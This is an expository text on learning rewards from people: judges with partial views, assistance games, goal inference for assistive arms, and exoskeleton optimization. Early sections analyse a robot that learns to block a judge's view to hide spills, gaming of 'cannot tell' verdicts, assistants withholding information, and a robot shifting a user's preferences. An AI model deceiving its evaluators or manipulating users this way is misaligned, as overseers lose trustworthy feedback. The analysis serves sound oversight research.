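$$\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\mathbf\Gamma.$$

This set, the *ambiguity*, contains every change to the return that a reward on states can produce and that averages to zero under each of the judge's beliefs. Adding 40 points for a hidden spill and subtracting 10 for a hidden clean table is such a change, unless other videos rule it out. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the judge's choices determine which policy is best.

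In four small simulations where standard training chose a wrong policy, Lang and colleagues found the best policy in three by modelling the judge's belief. Their theory predicted that the feedback would leave some ambiguity in one of those three as well, and they attribute that success to luck. The judge was also a program whose belief they knew exactly. They warn that some return functions consistent with the feedback can lead to worse policies than ignoring the judge's limited view would.

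Nobody can write down a real person's belief about every possible sequence of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the person believes about a few features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. If the program has the information that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can attribute her approval to the grasp rather than to the hand's position in front of the ball.

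This can work even if she never sees the relevant event. In the soup example, a visibly clean table earns 10 points and a blocked view earns 8.4. The probability she assigns to a spill is 0.2 higher when the view is blocked, so a spill lowers the score by $1.6/0.2=8$ points. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all observations linearly span the combinations of features that can occur.

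The result is sensitive to the belief model. If the engineer assumes that she suspects a spill 40 per cent of the time, double the actual rate, the inferred penalty for a spill drops to 4. Carrying fast then appears to average 8 points, more than carrying slowly, so the robot learns to carry fast despite the spills. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the return, but the error in this example is not small.

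Lang and Forré also show that an inexact model can be enough if it can represent every return function and pattern of feedback compatible with the true model, and itself leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained network, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this.

### What each remedy takes for granted

Modelling the judge's belief helps only if engineers can find out what she believes. Adding a camera avoids that problem, but the camera must show what the judge needs to decide, and the policy must not be able to block that view too. *INSPECT* (2026) uses recordings of people getting help with assembly work to learn which views a robot should provide. On gearbox assemblies, people rated the views it selected as easier to verify. This is evidence that better views help a judge, but the evaluation used recorded scenes,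 so it doesn't show that a policy trained on her verdicts would stop hiding things.

Showing the judge sensor logs works only if she can interpret them and the robot can't affect what they record. A scale in the tray would register lost soup even with the camera blocked, unless the policy learned to press on the tray. Logs also take time to read. Lang and colleagues mention a compromise that combines many judgments from partial observations, which take less effort, with some from full observations. For instance, the judge could walk over to the table after one delivery in ten, as long as the robot can't tell which deliveries she will check.

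A "cannot tell" option helps only when the judge knows she is missing something. A judge who mistakes a hand in front of an object for a grasp has no reason to choose it. An "equivalent" option is no substitute, because choosing it means rating the two attempts as equally good.

Discarding attempts on which the judge abstains can favour hidden failures, just as it can when a reward model abstains. If she answers "cannot tell" whenever the tray blocks her view, the robot that hides only its spills is scored only on its clean deliveries and averages 10 points, up from 9.2 when she guessed. Engineers can watch for this by tracking the share of attempts that get a definite verdict, as *AgentDecept* does for its auditor. Here that share would fall from 100 to 50 per cent when the robot learned to hide its spills, a sign that something had changed.

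### When a well-meaning assistant should withhold something

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that penalising a robot whenever it reduces what a person can observe can sometimes do harm. In their model, a person and an assistant share the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, and each may observe only part of the state. An action counts as *observation interference* if another action would have had the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but given the person more information.

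In one example, a person must choose one of several software versions to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her system but can't tell her. It can only remove versions from her list, so its best option is to hide the incompatible ones. A kitchen robot that couldn't speak might likewise put spoiled food out of sight.

The assistant has this reason to interfere only if it knows something the person doesn't and has no free and reliable way to tell her. If either condition fails, some optimal solution involves no interference. Emmons and colleagues still expect the problem to matter in practice, because real communication takes effort and can be misunderstood. If the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she also learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. The assistant's behaviour therefore doesn't interfere when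 judged as a whole policy, and Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution that avoids interference in this sense.

That proof assumes that the person also acts optimally. If she picks whatever looks best at the moment, an assistant may gain by misrepresenting her options to learn her preferences, though not if the two can communicate freely. She may also make mistakes, especially when the options are close in value. Suppose one of two commands is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7 points with equal probability. If she knows the exact values, her choices earn 3.86 points on average under the same choice rule as before, with $\beta=1$. If she sees only a short summary of which command is better, she treats the better one as worth the average, 4 points, and earns 3.93. The gain from hiding the exact values is tiny, and it depends on that model of human error,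 which Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

The robot with the tray hides the puddle because the judge's score becomes its reward. The incentive can reverse when the person uses what she sees to make a decision. In another of their examples, an assistant tries to install software on a machine that keeps no logs, and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which earns her 1 point if the installation worked and loses her 2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is to skip the experiment and earn nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 points on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its own failures.

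## Inferring what the user wants

A robot that shares a person's reward but doesn't know the goal or preferences it depends on has to infer them from her behaviour. The usual approach treats them as a hidden parameter $\theta$ of the reward, written $R(s,a;\theta)$. In the kitchen, $\theta$ might be the mug she wants, or a list of numbers, such as how much she values speed compared with keeping the cup away from her laptop. The parameter becomes part of the state, and the robot keeps a belief about it, as it would about the position of a peg.

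Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues that a robot meant to help someone should never take its reward as given, because people are very bad at writing down what they want. Even a designer's written reward is then only evidence about $\theta$, as are the user's movements, corrections and orders.

### From a push on the joystick to a belief

To learn from the user's actions, the robot needs the probability of each action for every possible $\theta$. Most work uses the *noisily rational* model:

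$$P(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a';\theta))}.$$

Here $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the return she can expect if she takes action $a$ now and pursues $\theta$ well afterwards. The number $\beta\ge 0$ measures how reliably she picks the better action. At $\beta=0$ she chooses at random, and with a large $\beta$ she almost always chooses the best action. With two options, this is the same rule as for the judge who compares two videos. The belief then follows from Bayes' rule:

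$$b'(\theta)\propto P(a\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta).$$

Suppose a user is equally likely to want mug A or mug B. She pushes the joystick towards A with probability 0.8 if she wants A, and with probability 0.4 if she wants B, which stands a little beyond it. After one push towards A,

$$b'(A)=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

If the right mug earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 2, fetching A is worth

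$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2)=0.$$

Fetching A is no better than waiting, even though A is twice as likely as B. A robot that acted on the most probable goal would fetch A immediately. If the user pushes towards A again, and the second push depends only on her goal, the robot's belief in A rises to 0.8 and fetching A has an expected value of 0.4.

The result is sensitive to $\beta$. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 fit a user with $\beta=1$ for whom pushing towards A is worth 1.39 points more than the alternative if she wants A and 0.41 points less if she wants B. If an engineer assumed $\beta=3$, the robot would assign a probability of 0.81 to her wanting A after the first push and value fetching A at 0.43. It would then fetch A too early because the engineer overestimated how carefully the user steers.

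Goal inference can still help when the model is only roughly right. In an experiment Dragan describes, 234 people worked with a simulated robot to visit a set of points as quickly as possible. A robot that inferred the person's next target while she was still moving did better than one that changed its plan only after she arrived. To infer the target from an unfinished movement, the robot has to add up the probabilities of all the ways she might complete it.

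Four designs rely on the user for information about the reward that the robot lacks. They differ in what the user provides and what an engineer must specify beforehand.

| Design | What the user provides | What the engineer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference with shared control | Steering throughout the task | A model of how people steer towards each goal |
| Split reward | Steering, and a verdict at the end | The known terms of the reward |
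| Assistance game | Any behaviour, including teaching and orders | A model of how she responds to the robot |
| Weight learning | Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons | Usually, a list of features that might matter |

### Sharing control without a fixed list of goals

In *shared autonomy*, the user and the robot control the arm together. The robot infers her goal and blends its own action $a_R$ with her input $a_H$:

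$$a=\alpha\,a_R+(1-\alpha)\,a_H.$$

Most systems of this kind start from a fixed list of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, from September 2026, replaces the list with a *particle filter*, a method that represents a belief by a changing set of weighted guesses. Each guess, or particle, is a possible goal such as opening the oven. The system alternates between two steps:

1. **Propose goals.** A language model receives a description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals, and proposes what the user might want next. The program collects proposals until those that have come up only once make up at most 5 per cent of the total, then drops these rare ones. A goal that came up more often starts with a higher weight.
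2. **Reweight them.** For each goal, the program computes what the robot would do and compares that with the direction of the user's joystick input. The better the two directions match, the more the goal's weight grows.

The robot starts to assist when one goal's weight exceeds 0.8. In the mug example, this would be the break-even point if the penalty for a wrong mug were four times the reward for a right one. At that weight $\alpha$ is only 0.1, so the user can easily override a wrong guess. The robot caps each weight at 0.95 so that it can still adapt if she changes her mind. If her input points away from the action for every candidate goal, the robot returns full control to her.

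Twelve people from a university campus tested the system on tabletop tasks. They succeeded about as often and took about as long as with plain remote control, but they spent less time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred the new system. On tasks for which it had no prepared skills, the new system learned from the users' steering and reached 100 per cent success by the third attempt. A rival system, in which users said their goal aloud, succeeded about 67 per cent of the time, but participants repeated these tasks only with the new system, so practice may explain part of the gap. Printed markers on the objects also spared the robot the problem of recognising them.

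### Letting the user supply part of the reward

A robot can also learn to help without any list of goals. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from 2018, splits the reward into two terms:

$$R=R_{\text{general}}+R_{\text{feedback}}.$$

The first term of the reward covers what any user would want, such as not crashing. The second comes from the user, who might press a button once per attempt to indicate success or failure. The engineer doesn't need a formula for the second term because the robot only has to receive its value. The policy gets the user's control inputs as an additional observation and learns during training which responses to them lead to reward.

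To keep the user in control, the robot discards actions whose estimated value is much lower than that of the best one, then takes whichever remaining action is closest to her input.

In a video game, players had to land a spacecraft at a site that the robot could not observe. For a simulated pilot who reacted slowly, the robot's help raised successful landings from 15 to 29 per cent and cut crashes from 75 to 19 per cent. The robot alone landed at the right site in about 3 per cent of attempts. All 12 human players also landed more often and crashed less with help. However, the robot crashed more often when it was helping than when it flew alone. The researchers had also made the craft sturdier because the original game was too hard for people.

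When the engineers had a correct list of goals and a roughly correct model of the pilot, inferring the goal explicitly worked better than passing on the raw inputs. The split reward is therefore most useful when nobody can write down the goals, but it still requires someone who can tell whether an attempt succeeded. In a small test with a real drone, for example, an experimenter pressed a button after each flight to record whether the camera was facing the right object.

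### Assistance games

Emmons and colleagues modeled a person and her robot assistant as players in an *assistance game*, where both share a reward $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$ but only the person knows $\theta$. Each chooses actions in light of what the other may do, so she can act to teach the robot, and the robot can act to learn.

A user's actions mean something different when she is teaching the robot. Dragan compares an expert with a coach, who simplifies and exaggerates. In one example, on a map with two equally good destinations, an expert goes straight to the nearer one, which leaves the robot uncertain about the other, while a teacher visits both. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert will misread a teacher, and vice versa.

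The robot can also provoke informative behaviour. In a driving simulation, Dragan and colleagues gave a car a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about another driver. The car edged towards that driver's lane, because an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would not. A complete POMDP solution would not need this bonus, but was impractical to compute.

A user's orders are also evidence of what she wants. Suppose the robot in the mug example begins to reach for A, slowly enough for the user to stop it. If she stops it whenever she wants B, and only then, the robot scores an average of $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times0\approx0.67$ points, compared with 0 if it fetches A whether or not she tries to stop it. Dragan reports a proof that a robot that treats orders as information about its objective has a positive incentive to accept them.

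That incentive depends on how often she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong order with probability $\varepsilon$, and the robot's belief in A is $b$, letting her decide is worth

$$b(1-\varepsilon)-2(1-b)\,\varepsilon.$$

At a belief of 2/3, this beats fetching A regardless as long as she errs less than half the time. At a belief of 0.9, fetching A regardless is worth 0.7, so she must err less than 18 per cent of the time. An overconfident robot would therefore have less reason to obey her, and it might be overconfident only because its $\beta$ is too high.

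### Learning how much each thing matters

For many tasks the user's goal is clear, but it isn't clear how she wants the robot to carry it out. Engineers often describe such preferences with features $\phi(s)$, such as the distance from a laptop or the tilt of a cup, and a weight for each. The reward is then $R(s;\theta)=\theta\cdot\phi(s)$. As Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain, the same rule can combine several kinds of evidence:

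$$P(\theta\mid D,C,K)\propto P(D\mid\theta)\,P(C\mid\theta)\,P(K\mid\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

$D$ stands for demonstrations, which outline the whole task; $C$ for corrections to part of a motion; and $K$ for comparisons between motions. The formula assumes the three are independent given $\theta$.

Demonstrations can be misleading about anything the teacher neglected. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee. She keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The standard update treats this as evidence that she doesn't mind the mug passing near people, and later questions must first correct that error.

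Their method, published in October 2026, sorts the features into those she taught well, those she neglected and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps the belief about the first group, erases it for the second and holds the weights of the third near zero. The program then shows her two motions and asks which she prefers. It picks the pair that maximises

$$I(\theta;q)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_q[H(\theta\mid q)],$$

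where $q$ is her answer and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the average drop in uncertainty, which is largest for pairs that differ in the neglected features. Certainty was a poor reward for inserting pegs, but here it only guides the choice of question.

In simulation, motions chosen with this method scored 13.0 per cent higher after five questions than those chosen with standard active questioning, and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one arrangement. Errors in the sorting step reduced the benefit by causing the program to erase correct beliefs.

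Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people, who each answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. Correcting the belief improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature the robot was uncertain about. Doing both helped more than expected from the separate gains. However, the researchers told participants which preferences to express and gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the whole method works when people express their own preferences.

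Directing attention to one feature also left one participant unsure how much priority to give it over the others. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the benefit of these explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers carried no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

Participants rated the physical demand of choosing between motions at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for guiding the arm by hand in an earlier study with different people. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant. Questions also interrupt the user, so a deployed robot would have to weigh the value of each question against the interruption.

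### Carrying an intent to new objects

Weights learned for one set of objects may not apply to another. For example, a robot shown how to pack a paintbrush for an art class may not handle modelling clay as the user wants. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, March 2026) uses a language model to infer the purpose behind the demonstrations. The model receives motions the user preferred alongside ordinary motions in the same scenes, and writes a short description of the user's intent, such as packing art supplies.

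In a new scene, the language model matches each object to one from training that serves the same purpose, or marks it as irrelevant. Clay is matched to the paintbrush, while a toothbrush, which looks similar and has a similar name, is not. The learned reward then scores the motion as if it involved the matched objects:

$$\tilde R(\xi')=R_\theta\bigl(f(\xi')\bigr).$$

Here $\xi'$ is a motion in the new scene and $f$ replaces the new objects with their matches. Neither the reward nor its weights change.

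Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, measuring how often the reward ranked the preferred motion in a pair higher. They compared it with methods that matched objects by appearance, by name, or with the same language model but no inferred intent. GIFT did 20 per cent better than the next best method on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7 per cent better on two simpler tasks. With demonstrations from a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured the clay and, for a user who was storing valuables, a phone.

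The simulated robot received the correct name for every object, but in practice a camera system would have to provide these names. The language model can also choose the wrong level of generality. A paintbrush fits "art supplies" and "painting supplies" equally well, but only the first category includes clay. GIFT has no way to abstain when it is uncertain, though Amin and colleagues suggest asking the user then.

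### Behaviour alone can't separate wishes from errors

All these methods need a model of how wishes lead to behaviour. The noisily rational model shows why behaviour cannot supply that model by itself. The formula contains only the product $\beta Q$, and

$$\beta Q=(-\beta)(-Q).$$

A user who wants mug A and usually steers well behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid A and reliably steers badly. The model rules out the second explanation by assuming, without evidence from the data, that $\beta\ge0$. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 result that this problem is general. Many combinations of wishes and ways of acting explain the same behaviour, and preferring the simplest is not enough to find the true one.

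Everyday errors matter more in a kitchen. If a tremor pushes the joystick towards A 80 per cent of the time whatever the user wants, a push towards A is no evidence that the user wants A. The robot's belief that the user wants A should stay at 0.5, but a robot that uses the original model would still compute 2/3. At a belief of 0.5, fetching A is worth −0.5.

Schwarzer and colleagues respond by training a network on tasks whose rewards are already known. The network takes examples of a person's behaviour and learns to predict the reward directly, without an explicit model of the person's errors. They prove that with enough data this gives the best possible predictions, if people behave the same way during training and deployment. In simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor.

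To measure the tremor in the mug example, an engineer could ask the user to fetch a named mug several dozen times and count how often she pushes towards A, depending on which mug was named. The counts would be unreliable if she steered differently when tired or when choosing for herself. Still, Schwarzer and colleagues note that people have little trouble allowing for each other's mistakes, so reasonable assumptions can evidently work well.

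### The right explanation may be missing

The probabilities in a belief always add up to 1, even when the truth is not among the options. Suppose the user wants a third mug, C, which stands next to A but isn't on the robot's list. After three pushes in that direction, the belief in A is 8/9, and the robot values fetching A at 0.67 points, although the true value is −2. The particle filter's safeguard doesn't help, because her pushes match the action for A very well. The robot can correct this error only if a new proposal includes C.

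A missing feature causes the same kind of error. If the user wants clean mugs and the clean ones happen to be blue, a robot with a feature for colour but none for cleanliness will wrongly infer that she likes blue.

Mehta and Losey avoid a fixed list of features by training a neural network as the reward. The network learns to score the user's demonstrations and corrections above slightly altered versions of the same motions, and to reproduce her rankings. They report that it learned tasks, particularly new or unexpected ones, more accurately than existing methods did. But a more flexible network won't help if the robot's cameras can't show whether a mug is clean.

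### People can't always show what they want

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider a user who wants an assistive arm to carry coffee upright. The joystick is hard to use, and her best attempt spills 75 per cent of the coffee. Whether this suggests that she wants to spill it depends on the options she had, which they call her *choice set*.

For example, suppose $\beta=5$ and a person spills 75 per cent of a cup of coffee. Beforehand, the robot considered it equally likely that she wanted to keep the coffee in the cup or to spill it. The reward is minus the fraction spilled in the first case and plus that fraction in the second. If the robot assumes she could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, its belief that she wanted to keep the coffee in the cup falls to 8 per cent. If it assumes her only alternative was to spill everything, the belief rises to 78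 per cent.

Jonnavittula and Losey argue that it is safer for a robot to underestimate a user's abilities than to overestimate them. They prove that a robot that overestimates a perfectly rational user can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates her will at worst learn nothing. Their method therefore compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, such as the same motion with small errors or fewer joystick commands.

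In a study with ten students, this gave more accurate rewards than assuming that the users could do anything. The difficulties were artificial. For example, the cup tilted whenever the arm moved sideways. The study is therefore weak evidence about people with lasting impairments, who may have adapted to them in ways the method does not account for.

### The robot may change what she wants

Robots can influence what people do without changing what they want. Dragan describes an arm that presents an object so that the most comfortable way to take it also makes it easy to put down. The user still wants an easy handover, and the robot helps her get one. It is harder to judge a robot that changes $\theta$, which represents what the user wants.

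Suppose a user wants mug A, which is on a high shelf. The robot succeeds in fetching A only 70 per cent of the time, but always succeeds with mug B. If it brought her only B for a month, she would get used to B and prefer it from then on. The robot earns 1 point each time it delivers the mug she currently prefers, and nothing otherwise. Over ten months, always trying to fetch A earns an average of 0.7 points per request. Always fetching B earns nothing in the first month and 1 point per request after that, an average of 0.9. A robot that maximises this reward over ten months will therefore bring her B while she still wants A, until she comes to prefer B.

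Scoring everything by her original preference removes this incentive, but the robot would then also have to ignore a change of mind it didn't cause. More data won't settle the matter, because even if the robot knew both her earlier and later preferences exactly, someone would still have to decide which one counts.

A partial answer is to score each request separately by what she wants at the time. Going for A today is then worth 0.7 and fetching B is worth nothing, whatever she might want next month. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* similarly tracks a changing goal and helps with the most likely one, without planning to alter it. Under this scoring, the robot gains nothing by changing her preferences, but it can still change them by accident. She may start asking for B because the robot so often fails to bring her A.

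## Measuring a user's effort, comfort and disapproval

A walking aid is meant to change how hard its user has to work, whereas a robot that fetches mugs should not change what its user wants. The aid's reward depends on a state of the user's body or mind, and her actions may reveal little about that state. Engineers draw on four sources of evidence about it.

| Source | Example | Time for one reading | What has to hold |
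|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Energy use, calculated from the breath | Two minutes or more | The error is smaller than the improvement |
| Bodily proxy | Movement, recorded by wearable sensors | About 10 seconds | The signal still tracks effort when the device is helping |
| Report | The user picks the setting she likes | About 20 seconds | She can feel the difference and stands by her choice |
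| Reaction | Brain activity after a robot's mistake | About 2 seconds | She notices the mistake, and the decoder works for her |

Most of the evidence comes from *exoskeletons*, wearable frames with motors that help move the joints. They are a good test case because a laboratory can measure a wearer's energy use slowly but fairly accurately, and check faster measures against it.

### Searching for settings while the wearer walks

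*Metabolic cost* is the rate at which a person uses energy, usually given in watts per kilogram of body mass. Researchers use a mask to measure the oxygen the person takes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out, calculate this rate from the two with a standard equation, and then subtract the person's resting rate.

*Human-in-the-loop optimization* searches for the device settings that most improve such a measurement for one wearer. Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, used it with ten adults aged over 65, who wore an exoskeleton on each ankle. Motors beside the treadmill pulled on cables that helped push the foot down once per step. The search repeated four steps:

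1. **Propose.** A program chooses the size of the peak torque (turning force), its timing within the stride, and how long the torque takes to build up and fade.
2. **Walk.** The wearer walks with these settings for two minutes, on a treadmill that follows her own pace.
3. **Estimate.** The program estimates her energy use from her breath.
4. **Update.** After a batch of settings, the program ranks them and moves its search towards the best.

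Estimation takes more than reading a number off the mask, because breathing lags behind effort. A common model of the lag is

$$m(t)=m_\infty+(m_0-m_\infty)\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $m_0$ is the rate before the change of settings and $m_\infty$ the rate at which it will settle. If $\tau$ were 40 seconds, the reading would cover 78 per cent of the change after one minute and 95 per cent after two. Single breaths are noisy, so the program fits the whole curve and takes $m_\infty$ from the fit. Lakmazaheri and colleagues cite an error of about 4 per cent for this shortcut, compared with averaging six minutes of data.

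The update uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. It draws each batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the four settings, then recentres the distribution on a weighted average of the best candidates. Only the ranking within a batch matters, so an error that shifts every reading in the batch equally doesn't change the update. This is useful when the wearer is still learning to walk with the device and her energy use falls from hour to hour whatever the settings.

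In reinforcement learning terms, each group of settings is an action, and the reward is the negative of the measured cost. Each participant tried 96 actions over 192 minutes of walking.

### Why the reward needs speed as well as energy

On a treadmill that follows the wearer's pace, an optimizer that minimised only the rate of energy use could succeed by making the wearer walk slowly. Suppose she walks at 1.3 m/s in normal shoes and uses 3.0 W/kg. An awkward setting slows her to 0.9 m/s, where she uses 2.4 W/kg. Her rate of energy use has fallen by 20 per cent, but she uses 16 per cent more energy per metre.

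Lakmazaheri and colleagues therefore minimised

$$\text{cost}=\left(\frac{c_{\text{time}}}{c^0_{\text{time}}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{c_{\text{energy}}}{c^0_{\text{energy}}}\right)^2.$$

Here $c_{\text{time}}$ is the time to walk one metre, $c_{\text{energy}}$ is the metabolic cost, and the zeros mark the wearer's values in normal shoes. Normal walking scores 2, and the awkward setting scores $(1.3/0.9)^2+0.8^2\approx2.73$, so the optimizer would reject it.

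Squaring the terms favours balanced improvements. A setting that cuts both terms to 0.9 scores 1.62, while one that cuts energy to 0.7 and raises time to 1.1 scores 1.70, although both pairs add up to 1.8. A large gain in one term can still outweigh a loss in the other. Halving energy while taking 10 per cent more time scores 1.46, which is better than the balanced setting. Lakmazaheri and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that squaring ensures this can't happen. The equal weights are a guess about what wearers want, since nobody knew how older adults trade speed against energy.

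After the search, participants walked with their optimized settings in a separate session.

| Compared with | Speed | Energy use | Energy per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exoskeleton applying no torque | +8% | −19% | −25% |
| Normal shoes | +4% | −13% | −16% |

The comparison with no torque separates the effect of the assistance from the burden of wearing the device. All three differences in that row are statistically significant, but none in the second row are. Eight of the ten people improved in both speed and energy use. Across all ten, the change in energy use ranged from a 41 per cent drop to a 6 per cent rise.

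The study doesn't show how much of this came from personalising the settings. The final session left out the generic settings to limit how far people had to walk. On average, the optimized settings were close to the generic ones; peak torque, for example, averaged 0.54 newton metres per kilogram of body mass in both. Individual settings varied a good deal, but generic assistance plus four hours of practice might have achieved much of the same result. Participants also hadn't finished learning by the end of the search. The variability of their step rate, which tends to fall as people master a device, had dropped from 95 per cent above normal to 42 per cent above.

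### When the saving is smaller than the error

The same method did badly with powered artificial feet. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, Welker, Voloshina and colleagues (2021) ran eight searches for energy-saving settings, using several types of controller, with five people who had one leg missing below the knee. In three searches, participants used less energy with the optimized settings than with generic ones, by 1.2, 3.0 and 3.5 per cent, but in the other five they used between 0.5 and 9.1 per cent more. In seven of the eight, they also used more energy with the optimized device than with their own prosthesis.

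Energy measurements from the breath have an error of 2 to 3 per cent, so Welker and colleagues don't count even the best saving as meaningful. More readings would help, but how many? Suppose single readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The difference between two averages of $n$ readings then has a standard error of

$$3\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\ \text{per cent}.$$

To detect a difference of 2 per cent at two standard errors, we need $2=2\times3\sqrt{2/n}$, which gives $n=18$ readings per setting. At two minutes a reading, comparing two settings takes 72 minutes of walking. Even then, if the true difference is exactly 2 per cent, the measured difference will fall below the threshold half the time.

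Welker and colleagues measured each of the two settings twice in the final trials. Under the same assumptions, two standard errors come to 6 per cent, which is larger than all of the savings and three of the five increases. The series is therefore better evidence that optimization brought no large benefit than that it did harm. A 24 per cent saving, which the same kind of search had achieved with an ankle exoskeleton, would have stood out.

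Averaging removes only independent errors. If the wearer tires steadily, the last setting tested looks worse, no matter how often researchers repeat the same order. Testing the settings in one order and then in reverse, as both studies did, can cancel a steady drift but doesn't correct a miscalibrated sensor.

Even when one participant spent ten minutes on each setting instead of two, the search still ended with settings that required 7.2 per cent more effort than generic ones. The extra time also allowed a comparison between the early estimate and the later average. The two differed by about 6 per cent and agreed on the best setting in a batch only half the time, though two of the top three always matched.

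Welker and colleagues suspect that the wearers' circumstances explain the results better than the controllers do. A person with an artificial foot can't feel the ankle that the program is adjusting. She has already learned to walk with another device, and she may care more about not falling than about saving energy. If she does, energy use would be the wrong reward even if it were measured perfectly. The series tested only one or two people per controller, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

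### Faster stand-ins for the breath

Ramadurai, Jeong and Kim (2023), in *Predicting the metabolic cost of exoskeleton-assisted squatting using foot pressure features*, add that the mask is uncomfortable and makes optimization outside the laboratory difficult. They trained a model to predict energy use from how the centre of pressure moves under the foot while a person squats in an ankle exoskeleton. With data from five people, its average error on unseen data was 0.55 W/kg. Energy use was higher when the ankle rolled outward, which they regard as a poor way to squat, so the same signal might also be useful for warning of injury.

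Motion sensors are another option. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Knee Exoskeleton Assistance* (Monteiro, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Slade and colleagues optimized a portable ankle exoskeleton that cut energy use by 17 per cent and raised walking speed by 9 per cent, compared with walking without it.

Monteiro and colleagues built their own estimator for a knee exoskeleton. Every 10 seconds, it estimates the wearer's energy use from body mass index and acceleration at the chest, wrist, waist and ankle. In a test with five people, the estimates were off by 26 per cent on average. Settings could still be compared despite an error of that size if it stayed the same between them. However, nobody wore the exoskeleton in that test. When a motor moves the knee, the same acceleration may take less muscular work, and an estimator trained on unassisted movement cannot detect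 this.

Monteiro and colleagues' reward also included *interaction torque*, the turning force between leg and device, as an indicator of muscular effort. If the leg and the device push against each other less, the wearer is probably working less. The reward gave energy rate and torque equal weights, but they are measured in different units, so equal weights don't imply equal influence. Dividing each term by a baseline, as in the older adults' study, would have made the trade-off easier to interpret.

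One woman tried 120 pairs of torque peaks in 20 minutes. Compared with no torque, the best pair reduced her estimated energy use by 7.3 per cent and interaction torque by 32.3 per cent. The device's maximum safe torque reduced interaction torque about as much but raised her estimated energy use, apparently because it jerked her leg. An optimizer using only interaction torque could therefore have chosen a setting that made her work harder.

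### Letting the wearer choose

Wearers can also tune the device themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 healthy people a hip exoskeleton and a thumbstick remote. Participants could adjust four timings in the torque pattern, but not its strength, and stopped when they found a setting they liked. This took 10.9 minutes on average, at about 19 seconds per setting.

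Nobody had asked the wearers to save energy, but they used 16.6 per cent less at their preferred settings than when walking with the motors passive. Energy use didn't change significantly when the researchers shifted any one timing by up to 8 per cent of the stride in either direction. Many settings near the preferred one would therefore have saved about as much, so we can't infer from the saving whether the wearers felt their way to an efficient setting or chose on some other basis.

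The wearers were probably not choosing settings by how much energy they used. Franks, Bryan and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*, cite a figure of around 20 per cent for the smallest change in energy use that a person notices. Wearers can still feel a badly timed push, and may prefer settings that are comfortable or feel safe.

Reducing the energy cost of walking conflicted with comfort in Franks and colleagues' work. The earlier search for the best ankle assistance had often raised torque to its upper limit. When they began assisting several joints at once, participants found these torques too large to walk in comfortably, and the researchers lowered the limit by a fifth. Their optimized whole-leg assistance halved the energy cost of walking compared with walking in the device unassisted, though only in four people, all co-authors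 of the study.

With the artificial feet, by contrast, two of Welker and colleagues' participants chose settings that took more energy to walk with than any others in the final comparison, 14 and 6 per cent more than the generic ones. They had chosen them by talking an experimenter through adjustments until the device felt right. When the men tried the settings again without being told which was which, one said that his own choice "didn't feel good later", and the other complained that his had too little push-off.

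A more systematic search for comfort did no better. One wearer compared each setting with the previous one, for 23 seconds at a time, and an optimizer used his answers as its reward. He then liked the optimizer's result least of three settings and preferred the one where the search had started. Schäfer and colleagues cite an earlier study of an ankle exoskeleton in which people reliably found their preferred setting by feel, so unstable preferences aren't inevitable. A designer can check whether a wearer's preference is stable by hiding the settings and asking the wearer to choose again on another day.

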